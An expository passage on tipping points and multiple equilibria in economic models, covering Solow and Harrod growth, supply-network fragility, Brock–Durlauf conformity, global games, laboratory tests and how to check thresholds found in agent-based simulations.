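The ratio stops changing when v = s/n. With s = 0.12 and n = 0.02, it settles at 6, so the warranted rate is 12%/6, or 2%. Firms own 6 units of capital per unit of output, as they did with fixed proportions, but they now use methods that employ all 6. The two growth rates are still exactly equal, but no longer by coincidence. If people save 13%, the ratio settles at 6.5 and growth returns to 2%. The right-hand side slopes downward in v, so the equilibrium is hyperbolic and persists under small changes to the equation.

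Even limited flexibility in production widens the range of labour-force growth an economy can absorb. If technology allows any capital-output ratio between 3 and 8 and people save 12% of their income, that range is 1.5% to 4% a year. With fixed proportions, the economy can absorb only one rate.

Solow's adjustment is slow. If a is one third, the distance to 6 halves about every 52 years, so a ratio that starts at 4 takes about that long to reach 5. The adjustment also requires flexible wages. Solow pointed out that a rigid real wage fixes capital per worker, and unemployment then grows if capital accumulates more slowly than the labour force. So the ability to substitute between capital and labour removes the knife-edge only if prices adjust enough for firms to use it.

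The historical record mostly supports Solow. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled that if saving, labour-force growth and the capital-output ratio were all constants, steady growth would be "a miraculous stroke of luck". Yet sustained growth was not rare, though recessions disturbed it. Assuming a fixed capital-output ratio also encouraged a doubtful policy. Doubling the saving rate doubles s/C, so a poor country with plenty of rural labour could apparently double its industrial growth just by investing more. Solow (1994) noted that people sometimes recommended this, and that if development were so easy, it would be hard to understand why more poor countries had not done it.

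Halsmayer and Hoover (2013), in *Solow's Harrod*, argue that Solow misread Harrod, who allowed C to vary and was mainly concerned with the gap between warranted and actual growth. If firms expand faster than the warranted rate, they run short of stock and equipment, so they order more and push growth higher still. If they expand too slowly, they have surplus equipment and cut back further. The warranted path is therefore an unstable equilibrium, and its instability doesn't depend on any exact coincidence.

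Harrod checked how robust this instability was. If warranted growth is 2.5% a year and firms take six months to react, the instability holds unless the share people save of their extra income is at least 80 times the share they save of their total income. The margin is smaller if firms invest mostly for long-term reasons unrelated to current sales. Solow accepted in his Nobel lecture that flexible technology had not solved this problem, although he found Harrod's assumptions about investment unconvincing.

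Solow's model can also have a real tipping point. Suppose the population shrinks at very low incomes, grows as incomes improve, and grows more slowly once people are well off. Capital per worker can then have a stable equilibrium at a low level and an unstable one above it. After a small burst of investment, the economy falls back into poverty, but a large enough burst carries it past the unstable equilibrium and income per head keeps rising. A slight change in the saving rate moves the unstable equilibrium but doesn't remove it.

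### Steady growth needs an exactly linear equation

In Solow's basic model, income per head eventually stops growing. To keep it growing, Solow multiplied output by a technology factor that rises at a constant percentage rate, which means that each year's improvement must be exactly proportional to the current level. To see how much this depends on "exactly", let x start at 1 and follow

dx/dt = 0.02x^p

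If p = 1, x grows at 2% a year forever. For any other p, the solution is

x(t) = [1 + 0.02(1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p))

If p is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero. If p is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and x becomes infinite at a finite date.

| Years elapsed | p = 0.95 | p = 1 | p = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| 500 | about 3,300 | about 22,000 | about 1 million |
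| 1,000 | about 1 million | about 485 million | infinite |

The three cases have qualitatively different long-run outcomes, but they are hard to tell apart in the first century. After 100 years, the growth rates are 1.8%, 2% and 2.2%, a difference that wars and recessions would easily hide in real data.

The economist Charles Jones criticised growth models, particularly those in which research drives growth, for this dependence on linearity. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) replied that the theory of innovation-based growth is more general than it appears. But Li, Christiaans and Growiec extended the criticism to every model that can produce exponential growth. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, then showed that assuming an economy follows any regular path, such as a logistic curve, imposes at least one knife-edge condition. An infinitesimal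 change to some parameter can then invalidate the model's long-run predictions.

The knife-edge criticism applies to every model of steady growth, so it can't be a reason to prefer one of them to another. It still helps locate the exactly linear equation in a model, so that one can ask whether anything in the world keeps it linear. The case for linearity is strongest for population, because at given birth and death rates, twice as many people have twice as many children. It is much less clear why twice as much knowledge should produce exactly twice as many new discoveries each year. One option that Growiec describes is to make the population equation the linear one and add a mechanism by which population growth raises output per head. Even this version doesn't guarantee steady growth, because birth rates can change.

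Temple (2003), in *The Long‐Run implications of Growth Theories*, argues that economists' emphasis on long-run outcomes is often misguided and leads them to pay too much attention to knife-edge assumptions. The table supports this if the aim is to project a century ahead and p is known to be close to 1. With p = 0.5, x reaches only 4 after 100 years, so a larger departure from 1 matters even over that period. Harrod's mismatch matters sooner, since with fixed proportions a gap of one percentage point leaves nearly a fifth of workers unemployed within 20 years. The importance of a knife-edge assumption therefore depends on how far the true value might plausibly be from the assumed one, and on how quickly an error of that size grows.

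### Everyone switching at once

Some sharp results come from assuming that people are identical and that their options are interchangeable. Suppose a person can do a task alone with success rate h or give it to a tool with success rate q. If the person delegates a share d of tasks, the average success rate is

h(1 − d) + qd

This is a straight line in d, so the best choice is to delegate nothing if q is below h and everything if q is above h. At q = h, every value of d is equally good. Economists call a choice at the end of its range a corner solution, and options that replace each other at a constant rate perfect substitutes. If everyone has a success rate of 0.70, the share of people delegating jumps from 0 to 1 as the tool's success rate passes 0.70.

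Now let skill follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05. People still delegate everything or nothing, but they switch at different points. The share delegating is 16% when the tool's success rate is 0.65, 50% at 0.70 and 84% at 0.75. Near 0.70, each 0.01 increase in the success rate adds about 8 percentage points, which is a steep but continuous change. Each person compares the tool only with their own skill, so if delegating doesn't change anyone's skill, there is exactly one equilibrium share of delegators for each value of q, and no hysteresis.

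Granovetter's normal crowd was just as varied and still had a fold, because each new rioter could lead others to join. Differences between people smooth out a jump that happens only because everyone is identical, but they may not remove a jump caused by feedback between people's choices.

A second way to remove the jump is to make the options imperfect substitutes. Perhaps the tool is better at routine parts of the job and the person is better at the rest. In a standard formula for this, the best split is

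d / (1 − d) = (q/h)^(σ − 1)

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one option replaces the other. Suppose the tool is 10% better, so that q/h = 1.1. A person with σ = 2 delegates about 52% of the work, one with σ = 11 delegates 72%, and one with σ = 101 delegates more than 99.9%. The all-or-nothing jump appears only in the limit as σ becomes infinite.

The fixed proportions in the growth model are the opposite extreme, with σ = 0. One of Solow's examples was a family of production functions with perfect substitutes at one end. He left that end out because it would hardly be sensible there to insist on employing both labour and capital fully. So permanently idle capital and overnight delegation come from opposite extremes of σ, and most real pairs of inputs probably lie between the two.

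Modellers also sometimes write a cut-off into a rule, for example that everyone adopts a tool once it is 90% accurate. Some cut-offs are real, as when a university admits everyone who scores at least 60 and nobody who scores 59. Even then, if applicants' scores vary, lowering the pass mark from 60 to 59 changes the number admitted only a little. An easy check is to replace the cut-off with a steep but continuous rule and run the model again. When Macy and Evtushenko did this, the jump in riot size moved but remained, whereas the jump in delegation would disappear.

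### Firms that put themselves at the critical point

A parameter that sits exactly at its critical value is not necessarily there by coincidence, because the process being modeled can bring it there. In Solow's model, for example, the capital-output ratio adjusts to exactly s/n. In *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2021) found a case in which people's choices lead to a dangerous value.

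In their model, each firm needs m essential inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. Any supply relationship works with probability x, which Elliott and colleagues call its strength. A late shipment or a misunderstanding can make it fail. A firm can produce only if, for every input, at least one relationship works and the supplier at the other end can produce too. If each supplier can produce with probability r, then the firm can produce with probability

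R(r) = [1 − (1 − xr)^n]^m

If a supplier can produce with probability r and then delivers with probability x, all n suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − xr)^n. A firm that needs all m inputs can therefore produce with probability R(r) = (1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m. Suppliers have suppliers of their own, so in a very long chain r must satisfy r = R(r). As with Granovetter's crowd, the solutions are the points where the curve R(r) meets the 45-degree line.

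If firms need two inputs and have two suppliers for each, the curve touches the line at a fold, where x = 27/32 (about 0.844) and r = 64/81 (about 79%). When x is 0.85, about 86% of firms can produce. When x is 0.84, production in a very long chain collapses to zero, because failures in each tier cause more failures in the next. Elliott and colleagues call this critical value of x a precipice.

The drop is sharp only if supply chains are very long. With ten tiers of specialised suppliers, the same formula gives the share of firms that can produce as about 87% at x = 0.85, 83% at 0.84 and 42% at 0.80. The decline is steep but continuous, and at 0.84 it would take several dozen tiers for production to collapse.

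Firms can raise x, however, by paying to strengthen their relationships, for instance by visiting suppliers' factories or querying odd instructions before they cause mistakes. Elliott and colleagues vary κ, which measures how productive the network is relative to the cost of such investment. If κ is high, firms choose relationships stronger than the critical value. If it is low, they invest nothing. For a range of κ in between, they choose a strength almost exactly equal to the critical value. Elliott and colleagues proved this for deep networks in which firms need at least three inputs, and numerical calculations suggest that it also holds for two.

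To see why, suppose that κ starts high and gradually falls. Investing becomes less worthwhile, so firms let their relationships weaken until they reach the critical strength. There, the curve of reliability against x is vertical, so a tiny weakening of relationships causes a large fall in the share of firms that can produce. Each firm then has more reason to invest, because its suppliers are less reliable, which makes its backup relationships more important, and because it earns more from producing when fewer competitors can. These incentives stop relationships from weakening further. As κ continues to fall, reliability drops while the strength of relationships barely moves, until firms no longer find any investment worthwhile.

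A planner choosing x for the whole economy would never stop at the critical value, because just above it a little more investment yields an enormous gain in output at limited cost. Individual firms don't go further, because most of the benefit of a firm's reliability goes to its customers and to their customers. An economy of such firms can therefore look healthy even though a small shock to every relationship at once, such as a slight tightening of credit or a backlog in the commercial courts, would make production collapse. This assumes that firms can't strengthen their relationships in time to respond.

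The economy can still end up at the critical point when firms anticipate the shock, because if they think it is unlikely, each firm's best choice shifts only slightly. Letting new firms enter the market doesn't prevent this, since they compete away the profits that would have paid for stronger relationships. Elliott and colleagues also found a sharp transition when products differed in how many inputs and suppliers they had, so the precipice does not depend on firms being identical. If one product is at its critical point, every product that relies on it, directly or indirectly, is vulnerable too.

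Two other changes do remove the precipice. If firms need only one specialised input and have two suppliers for it, the share that can produce rises continuously from zero once x passes 0.5. If firms can buy every input on an open market from suppliers known to be able to produce, output also varies smoothly. For example, with two inputs and two suppliers for each, a fall in x from 0.85 to 0.84 lowers the share of firms that can produce from about 95.6% to 94.9%.

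The claim that real economies sit near a precipice therefore depends mainly on whether firms need several inputs that they can't quickly buy elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues cite evidence that they often do. When a natural disaster hits one supplier, its customers' other suppliers tend to suffer as well, whereas they would gain if they sold substitutes. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants shut down 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants, cutting the company's earnings by $2.83 billion. Such cases support the model's account of how failures spread between firms, but they are much weaker evidence that a whole economy is at its critical point. The strikes were a large disruption to one company's suppliers, while the model distinctively predicts that a tiny weakening of relationships everywhere would be enough to cause a collapse.

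## Multiple equilibria: feedback, differences between people, and information

In Elliott and colleagues' model, supply chains collapse because each failure makes others more likely. In Granovetter's model, riots grow because each rioter makes others more willing to join. A society needs feedback like this to have two stable states, but many societies with feedback have only one, so the strength of the feedback also matters.

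### More than one for one

Let r be the share of a population that does something, and let G(r) be the share that would choose to do it if everyone expected r. The equilibria are the points where G(r) = r. Suppose there are two stable ones, at 10% and 90%. Because G(r) equals r at both points, G rises by 80 percentage points between them, just as r does, so its average slope is 1. At each stable equilibrium G crosses the 45-degree line from above, with a slope below 1, so its slope must be greater than 1 somewhere in between. At that level of participation, one more participant brings in more than one other.

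If the slope is below 1 everywhere, there is only one equilibrium and feedback merely amplifies outside influences. Suppose the slope is s and a campaign directly persuades 1% of the population. They bring in another s%, who bring in s²%, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − s)%. This is 2% if s is 0.5 and 10% if s is 0.9. Participation still falls back to its old level once the campaign's direct effect wears off.

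A slope above 1 is necessary for two stable states but doesn't guarantee them. In Granovetter's crowd with a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 15, the slope reaches about 2.7, yet the model has only one equilibrium. The curve is steepest at 25 rioters, where half the crowd is willing to join, so it is already far above the 45-degree line.

The condition also makes tipping points hard to detect with small experiments. The slope at a stable equilibrium is always below 1, so a researcher who nudges a few people and counts how many others follow will find a slope below 1 whether or not a tipping point exists further away.

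### The pressure to conform

The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf gave the standard model of such feedback in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001). Each person chooses between two options, A and B. Let m be the share choosing A minus the share choosing B, so that m runs from −1 to 1. A's advantage over B for a given person is 2(h + bm) plus a private taste. Here h is the average private advantage of A, b is the strength of the pressure to conform, and private tastes follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve. If everyone expects m correctly, then

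m = tanh(bm + h)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The slope of the right-hand side is never more than b. If b is below 1, there is therefore one equilibrium whatever the value of h.

If b is above 1, there are three equilibria when h is close enough to zero. The outer two are stable, and the middle one is the boundary between their basins. The slope at an equilibrium is b(1 − m²), and two equilibria merge in a fold when this slope is 1. The folds are therefore at m = ±√(1 − 1/b), and substituting these values into the equation gives the values of h where they occur.

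| Pressure to conform, b | Two stable states if h is between | Share choosing A just before the upward jump | Share just after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.02 and 0.02 | 35% | 78% |
| 1.5 | −0.21 and 0.21 | 21% | 96% |
| 2.0 | −0.53 and 0.53 | 15% | 99% |

If neither option has an average private advantage (h = 0), an even split between A and B stops being stable when b rises past 1, in a pitchfork like the one between two equally good conventions. Because the pitchfork needs this exact symmetry, even a slight advantage replaces it with a fold, at b ≈ 1.06 if h is 0.01 and at b ≈ 1.30 if h is 0.1.

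In *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020), Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues propose using the fold deliberately to free a population from a wasteful technology. Two technologies compete, and each one's payoff rises as more people use it, but the wasteful one has an extra cost γ. People learn from past payoffs, and a parameter T measures how much they experiment instead of choosing whatever has had the highest payoff. If the value of full adoption is V, the equilibria follow Brock and Durlauf's equation with b = V/(2T) and h = −γ/(2T), where m is the wasteful technology's share of users minus the other's.

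Suppose everyone starts with the wasteful technology. As T rises, its share falls gradually to 69% and then drops to 15% at the fold. When T returns to zero, everyone ends up using the better technology, because 15% is well below the basin boundary, which is then slightly above half. Raising T again doesn't bring the wasteful one back either, so the change is irreversible with respect to T.

The method depends on the asymmetry. A jump from 69% to 15% corresponds to an extra cost of only about 4% of V, but if the cost were exactly zero, raising T would take the population to an even split, and what happened afterwards would depend on chance. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the method still works with bounded errors in the equations or when the benefits of shared use grow faster than linearly.

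It would be expensive, though. A government cannot set T directly, but it can have the same effect on choices by taxing the payoffs from both technologies at the same rate. If b starts at 4, the tax would have to exceed about 71% before the wasteful technology collapsed.

### How differences between people flatten the response

The pressure b equals J/s, where J is how much people care about matching others and s is the spread of their private tastes. If b = 1.5 and the spread grows by half, b falls to 1 and the population loses its second stable state, even though everyone still wants to conform as much as before.

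*The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* (Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, 2020) examines how differences between families affect campaigns against female genital cutting. Families have a reason to do what other families do, because the practice affects whom their children can marry. If all families were alike, they would all become indifferent between cutting and not cutting at the same share of families not cutting. Once a campaign had persuaded more than that share, it could stop and everyone else would follow.

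But families also differ in how much they value the practice itself or worry about its health risks, so each has its own threshold. The share of families not cutting then follows the same equation as in the riot example, q(t + 1) = F[q(t)], and the shape of F determines whether there is a tipping point. For example, suppose thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50%.

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Stable shares of families not cutting |
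|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.7% and 99.3% |
| 30 points | 8% and 92% |
| 35 points | 18% and 82% |
| 45 points | 50% |

As families become more varied, the two stable states move towards each other and merge at a standard deviation of about 40 points. Beyond that, only one stable state remains, so there is no tipping point, although every family would still switch if enough others did. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed families who respond strongly to others with families who respond weakly.

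They infer that if cutting and non-cutting families already live side by side, social influence has probably had its full effect, and a campaign should not count on it for further change. If nearly everyone cuts, the community may be in one of two stable states, or most families may prefer the practice, in which case there is no second stable state to reach.

Greater differences can also make a cascade easier, as when a wider spread of thresholds set off the riot in Granovetter's crowd. The mean threshold in that crowd was 25. With a mean of 75, a standard deviation of 15 instead removes the stable state with a riot, so a riot that everyone has joined dies down as the most reluctant people go home. A wider spread therefore tends to remove whichever state most people are harder to persuade into. Efferson and colleagues likewise found that endogenous change was always large when most families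 were already amenable to abandoning the practice and mostly absent when most were resistant, whatever the campaign's size and target.

When opinion is more evenly balanced, it matters whom the campaign persuades. Take the population with a mean threshold of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points, and suppose that persuaded families abandon cutting unconditionally. If the campaign targets the most amenable families, it must persuade just over half the population to start a cascade. If it persuades only the most amenable 30%, no one else follows, because the families with thresholds low enough to follow are already among that 30%. Persuading 17% is enough if the families are chosen at random, and about 15% is enough if the campaign targets the most resistant families.

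Programmes against cutting have traditionally worked with receptive communities, which this analysis suggests is the least effective way to set off a cascade. However, the analysis assumes that resistant families can be persuaded as easily as others. Efferson and colleagues cite a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities in which the people most in favour of cutting were the least likely to respond. When the model includes this, most of the gain from targeting them disappears, and in medium and large campaigns the policy maker's choices have little effect on how far change spreads by itself. Efferson and colleagues recommend targeting a random sample as the most reliable approach.

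Whom people know has a less regular effect. If families associate mainly with others who think alike, abandonment can become established in one part of the population before it is common everywhere. With a balanced distribution of thresholds and a campaign reaching 10% of families, chosen at random or from the most amenable, any degree of sorting produced more spontaneous change than none, and weak sorting generally produced the most. Stronger sorting isolates parts of the population from each other, so change that takes hold in one part does not reach the rest.

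Differences between people can even add stable states if people use the practice to mark their identity. In 1956 a council of male leaders in the Meru district of Kenya, widely regarded as doing the colonial authorities' bidding, banned female genital cutting. Thousands defied the ban over the next three years, and some girls cut each other with razor blades. In a model by Efferson and colleagues, where people imitate their own group and avoid the majority behaviour of another, the two groups could settle on opposite customs. One group then keeps the practice partly because the other has dropped it, and further persuasion in the group that dropped it won't help.

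### What people know about each other

A wide spread of tastes can remove a second stable state, but so can slight uncertainty about the facts, even when people are identical. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme discovered this effect of uncertainty in 1993, and *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) sets out their example.

Two people each decide whether to invest in a project. Each earns t if both invest, t − 1 if they invest alone, and 0 if they don't invest. If t is above 1, investing is better whatever the other does, and if t is below 0, not investing is better whatever the other does. If t is between 0 and 1, each does best by doing what the other does. Suppose t is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Then "both invest" and "neither invests" are equilibria for every t between 0 and 1.

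Now suppose that neither person knows t. Each sees only their own estimate x, which equals t plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Before seeing their estimates, they regard every value of t as equally likely. A person's expected payoff from investing is then x minus the probability that the other person does not invest.

Nobody invests if their estimate is below 0. For someone with an estimate of 0.10, the probability that the other person's estimate is below 0 is 24%, so they can expect to earn at most 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14 by investing. The same reasoning rules out investing on any estimate below about 0.15. But if nobody invests below 0.15, investing is also a loss below about 0.25, then below 0.31, then below 0.36, and so on. From the other end, everyone invests above 1, therefore also above 0.85, then above 0.75, and so on. The two sequences converge to 0.5,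 so the only strategy left is to invest if the estimate is above 0.5. Someone whose estimate is exactly 0.5 thinks the other person is equally likely to be above or below it, so their expected payoff from investing is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

More accurate estimates don't bring back the second equilibrium. With an error of 0.01, the switch is still at 0.5. The reasoning takes many more steps, though, because the second step now rules out investing only below 0.027. Two equilibria exist between 0 and 1 only when the error is exactly zero.

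The argument also works for a large population in which investing pays t − 1 plus the share of others who invest. The share investing is then

Φ[(t − 0.5)/σ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. With σ = 0.01, about 2% of people invest when t is 0.48 and 98% when it is 0.52. So the sharp change remains, and in the limit of no noise it is a jump, but there is no longer a basin boundary. If t falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and then recovers, investment collapses and recovers at the same point. Anyone hoping to push this population into a better state with a one-off campaign would be disappointed, since only a lasting change in t would help. The population can also be stuck in a poor outcome without having a second equilibrium to move to. Everyone would be better off investing whenever t is above 0, yet between 0 and 0.5 hardly anybody does.

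Morris and Shin conclude that the multiple equilibria in many economic models result from simplifying assumptions, chiefly that the economic facts are common knowledge. On that view, bistability can be a knife-edge result. People also don't need to follow the whole chain of reasoning to switch at 0.5. Someone who assumes that the share of others investing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and then makes the best choice, will switch at the same point.

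The uniqueness result depends on conditions, however. The reasoning started from estimates below 0 and above 1, where one choice is best whatever the other person does. If everyone knows that t lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the reasoning cannot start, and "always invest" and "never invest" are both equilibria however noisy the estimates are. The people in the model also choose once, at the same time, without seeing what others have done, whereas rioters can watch each other.

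### When public information brings the second state back

*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) studies what happens when people also have public information. In the model, people decide whether to attack a status quo of strength θ, such as a currency peg that a central bank defends with its reserves. The status quo falls if the share of people attacking reaches θ. Attacking has a cost and pays off only if the status quo falls. Each person has a private signal of θ with an error of σ_x, and everyone sees the same public signal with an error of σ_z.

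Let θ* be the strength below which the status quo falls. In equilibrium

θ* = Φ(sθ* + k), with s = σ_x / σ_z²

where k depends on the cost of attacking and on what the public signal happens to be. This has the same form as the other models, with θ* on both sides of an S-shaped curve, so the slope condition applies. The curve Φ is never steeper than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, and the steepest slope of the right-hand side is therefore s/√(2π). Hence there is a single equilibrium for every public signal if and only if

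σ_x ≤ √(2π) σ_z²

For example, if the public signal has an error of 0.1, the outcome is unique only if the private error is at most about 0.025. With a private error of 0.1 and some values of the public signal, the same status quo may survive or collapse depending on what people expect. Halving the public error cuts the limit on the private error to a quarter. Accurate private signals make people rely on information that others can't see, so their actions are hard to predict. An accurate public signal lets people predict one another, so they can coordinate on either outcome.

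Morris and Shin obtained a unique outcome by making private signals more and more accurate while leaving the public signal alone. Angeletos and Werning point out that the two are usually linked, because prices and news reports collect what individuals know. In their extended model, people first trade an asset whose value depends on θ, and its price serves as the public signal. The price has an error of

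σ_p = γ σ_ε σ_x²

where γ is the traders' aversion to risk and σ_ε measures random variation in the asset's supply. If the private error halves, the price error falls to a quarter, and its square falls to a sixteenth. So better private information now makes several equilibria more likely. They exist whenever σ_ε²σ_x³ is below 1/(γ²√(2π)). If γ and σ_ε are both 1, this means a private error below about 0.74.

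Angeletos and Werning obtained a similar result without a market by letting people see a noisy measure of how many others are attacking, a setting closer to a riot or a bank run. However, the conclusion for very accurate private signals depends on how prices reflect information. If the asset's value is only loosely tied to θ, some error always remains in the price, and the outcome is unique again once private signals are accurate enough.

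The dispute is therefore about what kind of information people have, and this can differ between societies and over time. In the year before Argentina's crisis of 2001–2002, bank deposits and the forward price of the peso worsened steadily, and newspapers reported on both. A model in which people have only private estimates would describe Argentina in that year poorly. It might be reasonable for people who are deciding whether to leave a declining neighbourhood and know little about their neighbours' plans.

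### Laboratory tests

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports an experiment in which students played the currency-attack game. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the 25 sessions. Each session had 15 participants, who chose repeatedly between a safe payment T and a risky option that paid Y if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer people were needed. Everyone saw Y in 13 of the sessions, while in the other 12 each person saw only a private number within 10 points of it.

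When everybody sees Y, theory allows a group to switch from the safe option to the risky one anywhere in a wide range. The table gives the predictions and first-time participants' average switching points for the version of the game that most groups played.

| | Safe payment of 20 | Safe payment of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Range with two equilibria | 20 to 76 | 50 to 76 |
| Switching point in the limit of tiny private errors | 44 | 64 |
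| Observed, everybody sees Y | 40.5 | 52.8 |
| Observed, private signals | 44.2 | 54.7 |

About 92% of first-time participants' choices fitted a simple threshold rule. In 24 of the 26 stages in which everybody saw Y, the risky option always failed below some value of Y and always succeeded above it. Groups also switched at similar points, with a standard deviation between groups of 4.5 points for the lower safe payment and 2.2 for the higher one, much the same as with private signals. So having two equilibria in the model did not make groups unpredictable, contrary to the common worry that public information destabilises markets.

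The global-games prediction did well for the safe payment of 20 and badly for the safe payment of 50. With a payment of 50, groups switched about 11 points before the predicted value, close to 50, the point from which the whole group gains by taking the risk together. Earlier play also had a small effect, as groups facing the payment of 20 switched about 5 points earlier if they had already played with a payment of 50. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that coordinating successfully in the first half may have made participants trust the group more. But the computer drew Y at random for each decision, so the experiment could not show whether a group stays in an old state as conditions slowly change.

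Later experiments contradict the theory's prediction about the effect of more accurate information. Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, varied the accuracy of private signals given to pairs of participants. In theory, as signals become very accurate, the switching point approaches the one at which the risky choice becomes risk-dominant, meaning it is the better response to a partner equally likely to choose either option. Participants with very accurate signals instead moved towards the efficient equilibrium, in which both take the risk whenever it would benefit both. When asked what they expected of their partners, participants with accurate signals were too optimistic and those with poor signals too pessimistic.

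Helland, Iachan and colleagues (2021) tested a game in which more scattered private information should lead to more attacks, but it made participants more cautious. A model in which people reason only a few steps about what others will do could explain this. This explanation is plausible because the argument for a unique equilibrium requires many steps. In the two-person example with an error of 0.1, three steps rule out investing only for signals below 0.25, halfway to the predicted switch at 0.5.

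Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) also found direct evidence that people can coordinate on something arbitrary. They showed participants random signals that did not affect their payoffs. When the signals were public and conspicuous, groups began to base their choices on them. Groups sometimes did the same when the signals were private but highly correlated, even though this was not an equilibrium.

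Together, the experiments are good evidence for sharp thresholds in groups, but they give little support to the claim that slight private uncertainty leaves only one outcome, at the point the theory predicts. They are weaker evidence about large populations, where people cannot learn as quickly what the group will do.

### Which state lasts longest

If a population has two stable states, chance will eventually move it from one to the other. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob (*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, 1993) and Peyton Young (*The Evolution of Conventions*, 1993) worked out which state it will occupy most of the time. In their models, people usually choose what would have done best against others' recent choices, but occasionally make a mistake. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all of its time in the state that takes the most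 mistakes to leave, which is called the stochastically stable state.

Suppose ten people play the investment game with t = 0.65, each responding to the share of the whole group that invested in the last round. Investing pays if that share is above 35%. Four people must invest by mistake in the same round to tip the group from nobody investing to everybody investing, while seven must fail to invest by mistake to tip it back. With a mistake rate of 1%, the group spends over a million times as long investing as not investing. By the same calculation, a large population spends more time investing than not whenever t is above 0.5, which is also where people switch to investing in the global game.

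The prediction is about the very long run, and even this group of ten would take about half a million rounds on average to start investing. It also assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both states. If people who are used to investing make mistakes 10% of the time and people who are not make them 1% of the time, the group spends more than four times as long not investing as investing. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996) that the right choice of mistake rates can make any of the stable states prevail in the long run.

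The two theories can also predict different equilibria. Suppose that a safe option pays 20 and a risky one pays 30 if at least 40% of a large population choose it, and nothing otherwise. With slightly noisy private signals, people act as if the share choosing the risky option were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The risky option then succeeds with a probability of 60%, so its expected payoff is 18 and people choose the safe option. With rare mistakes, 40% of the population must slip to leave the safe state and more than 60% must slip to leave the risky one, so the population settles on the risky option in the long run.

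## Noise, population size and speed of change in simulations

Solving Brock and Durlauf's equation gives all its equilibria, including the unstable one between the two basins. Most agent-based models have no such equation, so researchers run the simulation many times at each value of some parameter, plot the average result, and may report a threshold where the curve is steepest. One simulation of delegation to AI, for example, gives a threshold at a capability of 0.85. But every S-shaped curve has a steepest point, whether or not the model has a tipping point.

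### Two models behind similar curves

The equilibria of Brock and Durlauf's model are already known, so a simulation of it can show how this misleads. *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions* (Holehouse and Pollitt, 2021) solves a version with a finite number of people, N. Each person reconsiders the choice between A and B at random moments, on average once per unit of time, which could be a week. They usually pick whichever option has the higher payoff given what the others are doing. As before, b is the pressure to conform and h is the average private advantage of A.

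If b is 0.9, the model has one equilibrium for every h, but the share choosing A still rises from 33% to 67% as h goes from −0.05 to 0.05. If b is 1.5 and h is 0.025, the model has two stable equilibria, with about 8% and 93% choosing A, separated by a basin boundary at 47.5%.

Averaging over runs can hide this difference. Suppose 60 of 100 runs with b = 1.5 end near 93% and the other 40 end near 8%. The average is 59%, although no run settles there. As h rises, more runs end in the upper state, and the average climbs smoothly.

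Short runs cause the opposite error by making a very slowly changing state, such as one just past a fold, look stable.

### Testing a simulated threshold

The easiest test is a histogram of where single runs end. It has one hump with b = 0.9 and two with b = 1.5, with few runs between them. Two humps usually mean two stable states, but they can also appear if each run draws a new population and some populations contain more instigators than others. Rerunning one fixed population with different random choices distinguishes these cases. A single hump is weak evidence of a single equilibrium if every run started in the same basin.

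The next test is therefore to start runs from both extremes. *Noise reduction in coarse bifurcation analysis of stochastic agent-based models* (Avitabile, Hoyle and Samaey, 2014) simulated 40,000 consumers choosing between two products. When consumers gave others' choices a weight of about 5%, runs settled at an even split whether 50% or 90% of consumers bought the same product at the start. When the weight averaged 50%, runs that started from an even split locked into one product or the other.

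If more buyers always make further buying more likely, all other runs stay between the two extreme runs, so agreement between those two is good evidence of a single stable state. Otherwise, a run from another starting point could still end in a different state. If the extreme runs disagree, the model may have two stable states, or the runs may be too short.

A researcher can also sweep the parameter up and then down, starting each step from the state where the last one ended. With b = 0.9, a slow sweep follows the same curve in both directions. With b = 1.5, a large population jumps up at h ≈ 0.21 and doesn't jump down until h ≈ −0.21. A fast sweep produces a loop even when there is only one equilibrium, because the population lags behind the parameter. With slower sweeps, that loop shrinks towards zero width, while a loop caused by hysteresis keeps most of its width.

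Raising the number of agents shows whether the threshold is sharp and whether it stays in one place. In *Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation*, Toral and Tessone tested a model by Serge Galam in which people meet in random groups of up to five. Everyone in a group adopts the majority view, and ties go to a favoured opinion. In an infinite population, the favoured opinion wins if more than 34.7% of people hold it at the start. With 1,000 people, by Toral and Tessone's formula, its chance of winning rises from 10% to 90% as its initial support rises from about 31% to 38%. With a million people, the same rise happens between 34.6% and 34.8%. A transition that sharpens like this around a fixed value is real. If the model had one equilibrium, as with b = 0.9, adding people would reduce the scatter between runs but leave the average curve about as steep.

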